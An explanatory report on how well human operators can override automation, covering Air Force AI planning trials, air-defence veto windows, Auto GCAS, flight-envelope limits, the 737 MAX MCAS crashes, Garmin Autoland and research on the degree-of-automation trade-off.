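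Familiar advice also has drawbacks, because a tool that reproduces a controller's usual solution offers little they would not have thought of and may repeat their oversights. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean that the tool gives good advice, or only that its advice matches what the controller would have done anyway.

Some disagreements have no correct answer. In the fourth case of the flight-planning experiment, pilots chose between a slightly shorter route and one that kept further from the likely path of an isolated storm but took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the safer route. A designer who counts those ten as wrong to reject the shorter route assumes that everyone should weigh three minutes against the risk of a storm in the same way.

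### AI-generated courses of action

The US Air Force has tested whether AI can produce military options, called courses of action, much faster than a planning staff. A course of action is an outline plan for a military task, covering which forces would act, in what order, and with what support. The test series is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each test, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks building software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

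Decisions in the first DASH, in 2025, were seven times faster on average, according to Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. The next two produced more detailed figures.

| Test | Who gave the figures | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025: speed | Maj. Gen. Robert Claude | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
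| DASH-2: quality | Col. John Ohlund | Error rate similar to people's | No separate rate |
| DASH-3, September 2025: speed | Ohlund for the software, the Air Force for the people | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH-3: quality | Ohlund for the software, the Air Force for the people | 97% of options viable, for the best tool | 48% of options viable |

In DASH-2, the software had to match a target with the best available weapon. It gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons for the order, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) says AI was 400 times faster, which is the outlet's own calculation of options per second from Claude's figures. By the same figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing one set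 of options. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. Claude's figure of eight seconds covers only generating the options, not the time someone needs to read them.

Reading a system's options could take far longer than generating them. Ohlund said that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem. In practice, people can look only at the top of such a list, so its value depends mostly on the ranking.

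Claude also said that not all the options were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of software that proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. As in the hospital example, a function that ignores cloud can rank an unusable weapon first. In an official Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 options would be invalid, and subtle errors are hard to spot in a quick review.

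Two months later, DASH-3 tested a broader task that included planning airstrikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. The software's large apparent advantage over people, 97% to 48%, is not a fair comparison, because the first figure is for the best of several tools and the second is for the people's options overall. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not explain who judged an option "viable and tactically valid", how many options they scored, or whether they knew which ones came from software. The speeds are also loosely stated, since Ohlund describes the software as up to 90% faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one minute would be a reduction of about 95%.

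Ohlund himself gave several reasons for the low human score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and some forgot or misremembered it. One had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The software received the same documents, but the company with the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its program could use. The 97% therefore partly reflects careful human preparation, which a staff may not have time for when the data changes during a war.

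The later software probably improved, since many of the DASH-2 companies returned for DASH-3 with more experience of the problem. Claude had blamed some of the earlier errors on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. But DASH-3 did not really test the weakness he had described, because its simulation didn't fully include weather. Staff added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand, but a tool could still score well while recommending an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

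In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger test, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). It linked three kinds of tool, according to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. The first recommended options for dealing with a target, the second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and the third added supporting forces to make a full course of action. Airmen and members of the Space Force looked for faults in the software's logic and gave developers immediate feedback. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. This is one participant's account, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way.

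Omissions also accumulate when tools are linked in sequence. Suppose each of three tools keeps the best option 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The best option then reaches the final list only about 86% of the time. The person reading that list doesn't see the two earlier lists or the options dropped from them.

The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026, in which the tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data, but it gives no figures for speed or viability. The most favourable published result is therefore still the 97% from DASH-3, which came from one tool in one unclassified simulation.

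### Refusing an option and noticing a missing one

A list makes it very easy for an operator who dislikes the first option to take the second or refuse them all. Explanations can also help operators challenge the ranking. For example, a battle manager who reads that a weapon ranks first because it will arrive soonest can object that speed isn't the priority. But the software explains only the options it lists, so operators have no score or explanation to dispute for an option it never generated.

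The operator can find such an option only by repeating the search that the list was meant to save. In Claude's figures, the software gives ten options, and people needed 16 minutes to come up with three by themselves. If a battle manager needs 30 seconds to review each of the software's options, the review takes five minutes. If the battle manager also does the 16-minute search to check for missed options, the total is 21 minutes, which is longer than working without the software.

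Lists can also widen a person's choices. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, but a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. So the software may be most useful when it lists unfamiliar options, but users are least able to check those. Ohlund wants the software to prepare a "menu of decisions" for commanders, who would be even further removed from the original search.

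Operators can make quicker checks than a full search. They can write down their own first choice before opening the list, then ask why if it is missing or ranked low. They can also change a weight or relax a limit and see whether the order changes. In the storm case, relaxing two settings was enough to bring up the better western route. But changing settings only helps with factors the software already considers. No setting in that planning tool could account for errors in the forecast, so pilots had to consider them on their own.

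## How much time is left to override a system that acts by itself?

A system that only ranks options waits for the operator to choose one. From level 6 upwards on the ten-level scale, the system acts by itself, and an operator who disagrees has to notice, understand, decide and act within the veto window. Air-defence crews may have only seconds to override the system. In December 2025, two pilots had at least 19 minutes after their aircraft began an automatic emergency landing, and they let it continue.

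### A missile first detected at 20 kilometres

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe any particular weapon. A ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 20 kilometres away. Detection can come this late because the curve of the earth hides low objects. A textbook formula gives the greatest distance in kilometres, with both heights in metres:

radar horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

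With the radar 10 metres above the sea and the missile at 3 metres, the horizon is about 20 kilometres. The missile covers that distance in 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 25 seconds at 800 metres a second.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose tracking the missile takes four seconds, classifying it takes two, and launching an interceptor takes two. The interceptor averages 600 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship so that the wreckage falls short of it.

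| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is 2 km away | 60 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| Tracking and classification | −6 | −6 |
| Launch delay | −2 | −2 |
| Interceptor's flight to 2 km | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Left for the operator | about 49 seconds | about 11 seconds |

In 49 seconds, an operator can check the track's height and speed and call another ship. Eleven seconds is enough to press a button but hardly enough to investigate a doubtful track. By comparison, TCAS allows a pilot five seconds just to begin a practised response to a clear instruction, and FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft and get out of its way.

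The operator has the same 11 seconds to decide under management by consent and management by exception. If the operator is still undecided when time runs out, a ship under management by consent holds its fire and may be hit, while one under management by exception fires and may destroy the wrong object.

Commanders also have a reason to fire before the window closes, because an early launch leaves time for a second interceptor if the first misses. If it takes two seconds to see whether the first one hit, the crew facing the slower missile must decide within 38 seconds instead of 49. The faster missile leaves no time for a second attempt.

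Earlier detection is the best way to give people more time. Raising the radar from 10 to 25 metres extends its horizon to about 28 kilometres, which adds nearly ten seconds against the faster missile. Making tracking and classification instantaneous would add only six seconds.

### Consent and veto in air defence

An air-defence crew chooses a mode in advance, which determines what happens if those seconds run out. The modes of two naval systems, Aegis and Phalanx, closely resemble Patriot's. Aegis directs a US Navy warship's radar and missiles, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles that have got past the longer-range defences. Public descriptions of both systems are fairly general and vary between versions, so the table gives only an outline.

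| System | Needs consent | Allows only a veto | What the operator monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode | Tracks, their classification and the order of engagement |
| Aegis | Manual and semi-automatic modes | Automatic mode, for tracks that match preset rules | Tracks and their identities, from the ship's radar and other sources |
| Phalanx | Manual mode, in which the gun tracks a target and the operator orders it to fire | Automatic mode, in which the gun searches, tracks and fires | The gun's status and current track, plus a camera image on later versions |

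In Aegis's automatic mode, preset rules that the Navy calls doctrine determine much of the decision. They specify conditions such as a track's speed, height and heading. Speed alone would make a poor rule, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second and many anti-ship missiles fly only slightly faster. A strong tailwind can push the airliner past any threshold that still catches the missile. A rule that also requires a very low height separates them easily, but it misses missiles that approach from above. A crew has hours to think about such a rule beforehand, but only seconds to reconsider it once a track meets the conditions.

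The operator of a close-range gun has even less time. Suppose the gun detects a missile at 5 kilometres and has to open fire at 2. The missile covers those 3 kilometres in 10 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in under 4 seconds at 800. Tracking and classification take the same six seconds, which leaves the operator four seconds for the slower missile and none for the faster one. In practice, the operator's useful choice is whether to put the gun in automatic mode before an attack, and whether to take it out of that mode when friendly aircraft come near.

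That choice has its own risks. In 2003, a Patriot launcher fired because crews had left a mode on. Requiring consent doesn't remove the danger either. In 1988, people aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire on an Iranian airliner. Public documents also omit the detection ranges and reaction times an outsider would need to calculate how much time operators actually have.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

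A fighter pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after blacking out in a hard turn, losing track of which way is up, or concentrating on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over just before the aircraft would crash. The software compares the aircraft's position with stored terrain heights and keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. The software flies this recovery path when it would only just clear the ground.

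The system acts late by design. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, lists a design rule that the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so an earlier recovery would keep interrupting them.

A simplified calculation shows how late this is. A fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 480 knots, which is 810 feet a second, so it loses 405 feet of height every second. The software allows one second to roll upright, then pulls five g, of which gravity cancels about one. Pulling out of the dive uses

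(speed² / 4g) × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 680 feet

Adding 405 feet for the roll and a margin of 150 feet gives a trigger height of about 1,240 feet, three seconds from the ground. To give the pilot five more seconds to think, the system would have to trigger at about 3,300 feet, where many pilots would still be diving intentionally. A steeper or faster dive needs more room. By the same method, a 45-degree dive at 550 knots has a trigger height of about 2,800 feet.

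*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a 2002 military symposium, describes earlier proposals for a "safety net" that would temporarily take over from a partly or fully incapacitated pilot. Operators accepted the idea cautiously but doubted that it would be reliable or useful in combat. The need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

Taylor and colleagues proposed monitoring the pilot's brain activity, heart and eye movements to estimate how well the pilot was coping. The computer would then take on more or fewer tasks, under plans the pilot had agreed to beforehand. They considered disorientation most dangerous when the pilot is unaware of it. A system that waits for such a pilot to ask for help will act too late.

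Auto GCAS doesn't need to estimate the pilot's mental state, because a conscious pilot who intends to pull out would normally have started before the aircraft reached the trigger height. Reaching that height is therefore good evidence that nobody is in effective control. This probably makes the override easier to accept, since it takes little control away from a pilot who is still exercising it.

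Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot but lets the pilot override it. In the 30-degree dive, the recovery lasts about four seconds. If the software is right, cancelling the recovery will probably cause the crash. The override is therefore useful mainly when the position or terrain data are wrong, and a pilot would have to recognise this almost at once.

Some of the recoveries were clearly valuable. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. In one case the system engaged at about 2,600 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports another case, in which a pilot from an allied country passed out during training and the software rolled the aircraft upright.

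Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, with 12 saves and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count is dated, so the higher one may be newer. The laboratory also says the system moved to the F-35 in 2019. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, says it will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and describes a combined version that also avoids other aircraft.

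The laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured fall in deaths. The number of saves also doesn't show how often the software interrupted a pilot in full control, which is the best test of whether it triggers late enough.

### Hard and soft limits on the flight envelope

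Auto GCAS takes control only in the last seconds before a predicted crash, but flight-envelope protection operates throughout a normal flight. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads for which engineers designed the aircraft. Airbus and Boeing aircraft respond differently when a pilot tries to fly outside it.

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers translate the pilot's movements into control commands, have hard limits in normal operation. On the A320, for example, a pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far they move the sidestick. The computers also stop the wing from exceeding a maximum angle of attack. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Past 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back against the pilot, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

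The case for hard limits is strongest when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground. A pilot who sees a hill ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers hold the wing near its maximum lift without letting it stall. Without this protection, the pilot has to find that point by feel, and may pull too little and hit the hill or pull too much and stall. A soft limit on g would not help, because an aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight will stall before it reaches 2.5 g at any speed below about 205 knots.

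At higher speeds, a pilot may need to pull harder than the computer allows. Certification rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, so an airliner built for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. In a 20-degree dive at 350 knots, pulling out takes about 440 feet of altitude at 2.5 g and about 240 feet at 3.75 g. The stronger pull may damage the aircraft, but the 200 feet it saves could prevent a crash.

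In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled far past a normal bank angle and went into a long dive over the Pacific. The crew pulled roughly five g to recover. The aircraft lost parts of its tail, but everyone on board survived. Supporters of soft limits can cite this recovery, but hard limits on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

Hard limits depend on accurate sensor data as much as on aerodynamics. On Qantas 72, the computers protected the aircraft against a stall that did not exist, and the captain's sidestick had no effect for about two seconds. On Air France 447, bad airspeed data disabled some of the protections and left the pilots to avoid a real stall by themselves. Hard limits are the better choice while the sensors are working, because pilots in a hurry can easily pull too hard. But the crew needs a way to override them when the sensors are wrong,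 and needs to know when the limits are no longer active.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, the pilot's force on the column was not enough to stop the automation. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS originally activated during manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a single angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

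Pilots could easily stop or reverse this movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still read high, MCAS began again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB counts more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in the last six minutes, or about one every 18 seconds. The crew countered all but the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

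Small shortfalls add up quickly in such a cycle. If a crew leaves a quarter of a degree uncorrected each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position after ten cycles. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had considered only three seconds of MCAS action, or up to 0.81 degrees, and not repeated activations. At that rate, each ten-second movement on the Lion Air flight would have been about 2.7 degrees.

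The NTSB's account differs on one point, reporting that Boeing's simulator tests did include a movement to the full MCAS limit. More seriously, the NTSB also reports that the tests did not reproduce the other effects a false sensor reading would have in the cockpit. On the real flights, the same fault shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

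| | What Boeing assumed or tested | What the crews faced |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 1 second to recognise a failure, 3 more to react | 3 minutes 40 seconds to halt MCAS on the flight before the Lion Air crash |
| Activations | No repeated false activations | More than 20 on Lion Air 610 |
| Other alerts | None simulated | Stall warning, plus conflicting airspeeds and altitudes |

The response times come from ThePrint, which also reports that the crew in the Lion Air crash took up to eight seconds to adjust the stabiliser with the trim switches, which only partly countered MCAS. The four-second standard came from FAA guidance. The multinational Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) recommended re-examining the response-time standards. It found no studies that supported them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed-Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. The review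 also cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected an emergency.

Boeing had also assumed that a pilot could counteract a failure by moving the controls in the normal way. On earlier Boeings, pulling back on the column cut off a stabiliser that was running nose-down, as Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) explains. On the MAX, pulling back, the most instinctive override, did not stop MCAS, because MCAS had to act while a pilot was pulling back near a stall and the cutoff would have prevented that.

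The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight found an override. The captain moved the two stabiliser cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back, so he set them to CUTOUT again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a third warning light, but the NTSB's account mentions no report of the automatic trimming, and the next crew faced the same fault.

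### The cutout switches on Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 moved those switches, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. The captain fully reversed the second movement, but part of the first remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they turned the stabiliser motor off.

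The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The crew could then correct the remaining trim error only by turning a wheel in the cockpit, which gets harder at higher speeds because the load on the stabiliser grows. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators considered the wheel "not movable" above 220 knots when the stabiliser was at least 2.5 degrees out of trim. Until the pilots could move the wheel, they had to keep pulling on the column.

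FlightGlobal reports that the forces became "unbearable" and that the captain called, "Put them up," apparently meaning the switches. The Ethiopian investigators thought the crew were looking for another way to relieve the force. About 32 seconds before impact, someone made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived.

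The crew moved the cutout switches in time to stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer any further, but by then it was largely too late to recover easily. The cutout didn't undo the earlier movement, and it disabled the electric trim, which was the easiest way to do so. If the crew had used the electric trim to restore balance before moving the switches, they would probably not have needed the wheel. But they would have had to do both steps in the right order during an emergency, with a stall warning shaking the column.

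Ethiopian and US investigators still disagree about parts of the accident. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report, which gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB concluded that an object, probably a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia left out this evidence. It also objected to the finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all MAX operators four months before the accident. Neither objection affects the account of how the cutout switches worked.

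In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply as the first three safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and normally acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. These changes help a slow or confused crew far more than a better cutout switch would, because they reduce how often the crew must intervene and the harm if it doesn't.

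### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot can't. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself, for example after the cabin loses pressure. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

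That activation happened on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft began an automatic emergency descent. Autoland then selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew the aircraft there. Its synthetic voice broadcast "pilot incapacitation" and, in one message, predicted a landing in 19 minutes.

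The pilots were conscious. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the crew decided to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. It says they monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

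The operator also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The Air Current reports that one pilot said on the radio that they could use only the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they could not change it without cancelling Autoland. To speak to the tower, the crew would therefore have had to give up the automatic landing. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

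Leaving the system on was a reasonable choice if the operator's description is accurate, because taking over would have added work while the crew were dealing with an unexplained failure. But the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case, so the explanation comes from their employer. The choice also meant relying on a system whose safety case assumed that no capable pilot was on board. Phil Straub of Garmin told The Air Current that this assumption allowed the company to certify Autoland to lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners. A system with a small chance of failure may not be better than two conscious pilots, although it is far better than an unconscious one.

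The flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though pilots have legal authority to break rules when an emergency requires it. The supplement omits some limits that a supervising pilot would need to know, such as Autoland's inability to abandon a landing and go around. The crew had plenty of time to override the system during the approach, but if another aircraft had been on the runway, they would have had to notice it, cancel Autoland and climb away by hand, possibly with only seconds to act.

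Garmin designed the passenger's touchscreen to keep untrained people away from the controls but, according to The Air Current, gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. Letting a pilot use the radio without cancelling the landing would be an obvious improvement, but it would complicate the system for a passenger, who benefits from having very few choices.

Investigators have said little about the crew's decision. In its initial statement, reprinted in AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the FAA said that the aircraft landed safely after the pilot lost communication with controllers, and that the agency was investigating. The FAA later told The Air Current that its findings could lead to changes in training and procedures. The outlet argues that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not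 they had enough information to supervise it.

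## At which stage does the ability to override fall most?

MCAS and Autoland carry out actions, while the flight-planning tool and the icing displays only advised pilots. Comparing them can't show which stage of automation most weakens an operator's ability to override, because the tasks, people and faults also differ. To isolate the effect of the stage, researchers give people the same task with more or less of it automated, and then often make something go wrong.

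A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey gives the best-known answer, which is that the ability to override falls most when the machine goes from analysing a situation to choosing the response. This is plausible, but the figure that most directly supports it comes from only two experiments.

### Eighteen experiments, compared by rank

Onnasch and colleagues collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates a later stage, does more of the work within a stage, or both. Degree of automation has no unit, so nobody can say, for instance, whether a system that automates all of the analysis ranks above or below one that automates a little of the choice. None of the 18 experiments compared two such systems, so Onnasch and colleagues could rank the versions within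 each experiment, starting with fully manual work at zero.

They also had to rank the results, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. If a paper reported a statistically significant difference between two versions, the better one got the higher rank. Otherwise the two tied.

Onnasch and colleagues then used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of versions and checks whether the one with more automation also did better:

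tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

Suppose the automation fails and operators who had been working manually need 10 seconds to fix a fault, those with automated analysis need 14, and those with automated recommendations need 20. In each of the three pairs of groups, the one with more automation did worse, so tau is (0 − 3) / 3 = −1. If the last two times were swapped, the group with more automation would do better in one pair and worse in two, so tau would be (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. Ties make the divisor smaller. If the recommendation group did worse than the other two and those two tied, tau would be −2 / √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

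Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect. It would still be −1 in the first example if the times were 10, 10.1 and 10.2 seconds, provided the differences were significant. A large difference can also count as a tie if the experiment is too small to detect it.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across studies, which gave these results:

| Measure | Studies | Average tau with degree of automation |
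|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the operator takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They found no intermediate level of automation that avoided the trade-off, although some earlier researchers had recommended one.

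The routine benefit is the most secure of these results. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests for recovery and awareness, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction, and both results just passed the usual 5% threshold. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 6% for recovery and 10% for awareness, so neither would pass.

Most of the experiments, 14 of 18, also used students. Another used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they had very little data on experts. Of the three expert studies, only the one with air traffic controllers measured recovery, and it found that automation had no effect on recovery or anything else it measured.

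### The claimed boundary

Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at six experiments in which the degree of automation went from supporting analysis to supporting the choice of an action. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

They suggest that choosing an action helps a person understand the situation, much as people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. An operator who only receives a recommendation loses that benefit and is less prepared to take over.

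Two of the six are the icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder and the "sensor-to-shooter" experiment by Rovira and colleagues. Crocoll and Coury ran another, as did Cummings and Mitchell. The last two are both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. The meta-analysis's own table of results gives these taus for them:

| Experiment | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
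| Crocoll and Coury, 1990 | +0.71 | No figure | No figure |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | +1.00 | No figure | No figure |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues, 2007 | +0.84 | No figure | No figure |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 2011 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012 | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

Only two of the six have a figure for performance after a breakdown, and their average is about −0.91, so the reported −0.90 must come from them alone. (The routine figures average +0.74 rather than the published +0.68, which may reflect a different calculation.) The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The comparison therefore includes no result from an independent team, though that is no reason to doubt either experiment's result.

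The same two experiments also account for much of the overall recovery result. Removing them shrinks the average from −0.34 to −0.17, which is not significant across the other seven (one-tailed p ≈ 0.14). The proposed explanation has even less support, because only three of the six experiments measured situation awareness and two of those found no effect.

The boundary may still be real. Both experiments that tested it found a strong effect in the expected direction, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule about where the ability to override falls most.

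The icing and sensor-to-shooter experiments provide separate evidence about a different kind of failure. The meta-analysis's recovery measure covers automation that stops working completely, leaving the operator to do the job by hand. In these two experiments, the aids kept working but were sometimes wrong. Their errors did more harm when they recommended an action than when they described the situation, at least with the more reliable of Rovira's aids. These results support a boundary between description and recommendation for catching bad advice, but they are not further evidence for the −0.90 figure.

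### The nuclear-plant study

Jamieson and Skraaning, already sceptical of such findings in 2018, reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also didn't find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

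Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. They accepted that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, but raised five objections to the new study.

The most important point is that the fault in the failure scenario was in the plant. A valve didn't close, while the automation, a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that a good aid could easily help a crew deal with a plant fault, however automated the aid is. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong instructions.

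They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators to rate how important various plant parameters were. Those ratings partly test general knowledge of the plant, since an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

Wickens and colleagues' third objection was low statistical power, because the study had only eight crews in each condition. If eight crews each work under two conditions, a standard test will detect an effect of half a standard deviation less than a quarter of the time. Finding no effect in a sample that small is weak evidence that there is none. But low power doesn't explain the awareness result, because Jamieson and Skraaning did find an effect, in the opposite direction to the one the lumberjack model predicts. That result depends on whether the questionnaire actually measured awareness.

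The other two objections were that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings. The operators reported more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased. These ratings deserve some weight, since experienced crews may notice a risk that didn't cause an error in a few simulated scenarios. However, they might only reflect a dislike of the more automated versions.

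In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five points and said that the critique had misrepresented them. They still warned designers that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear study is a poor test of overriding, because the crews had no faulty automation to override. But this doesn't make the students' results more applicable to licensed operators. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, and designers still have very little evidence about how a trained crew would cope with a broken aid.

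### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the valve grew into a wider argument about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only cases where an automatic function breaks or stops for no apparent reason, which is what most experiments simulate. The broad one covers anything the operator didn't expect, so it groups together very different problems.

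Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition, and they proposed a classification with a separate category for "systemic" failures. This category includes cases where automation does what it was programmed to do, but with bad sensor data. Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX crashes fit this description. In the MAX crashes, no part of MCAS had stopped working, but the crews needed to override it.

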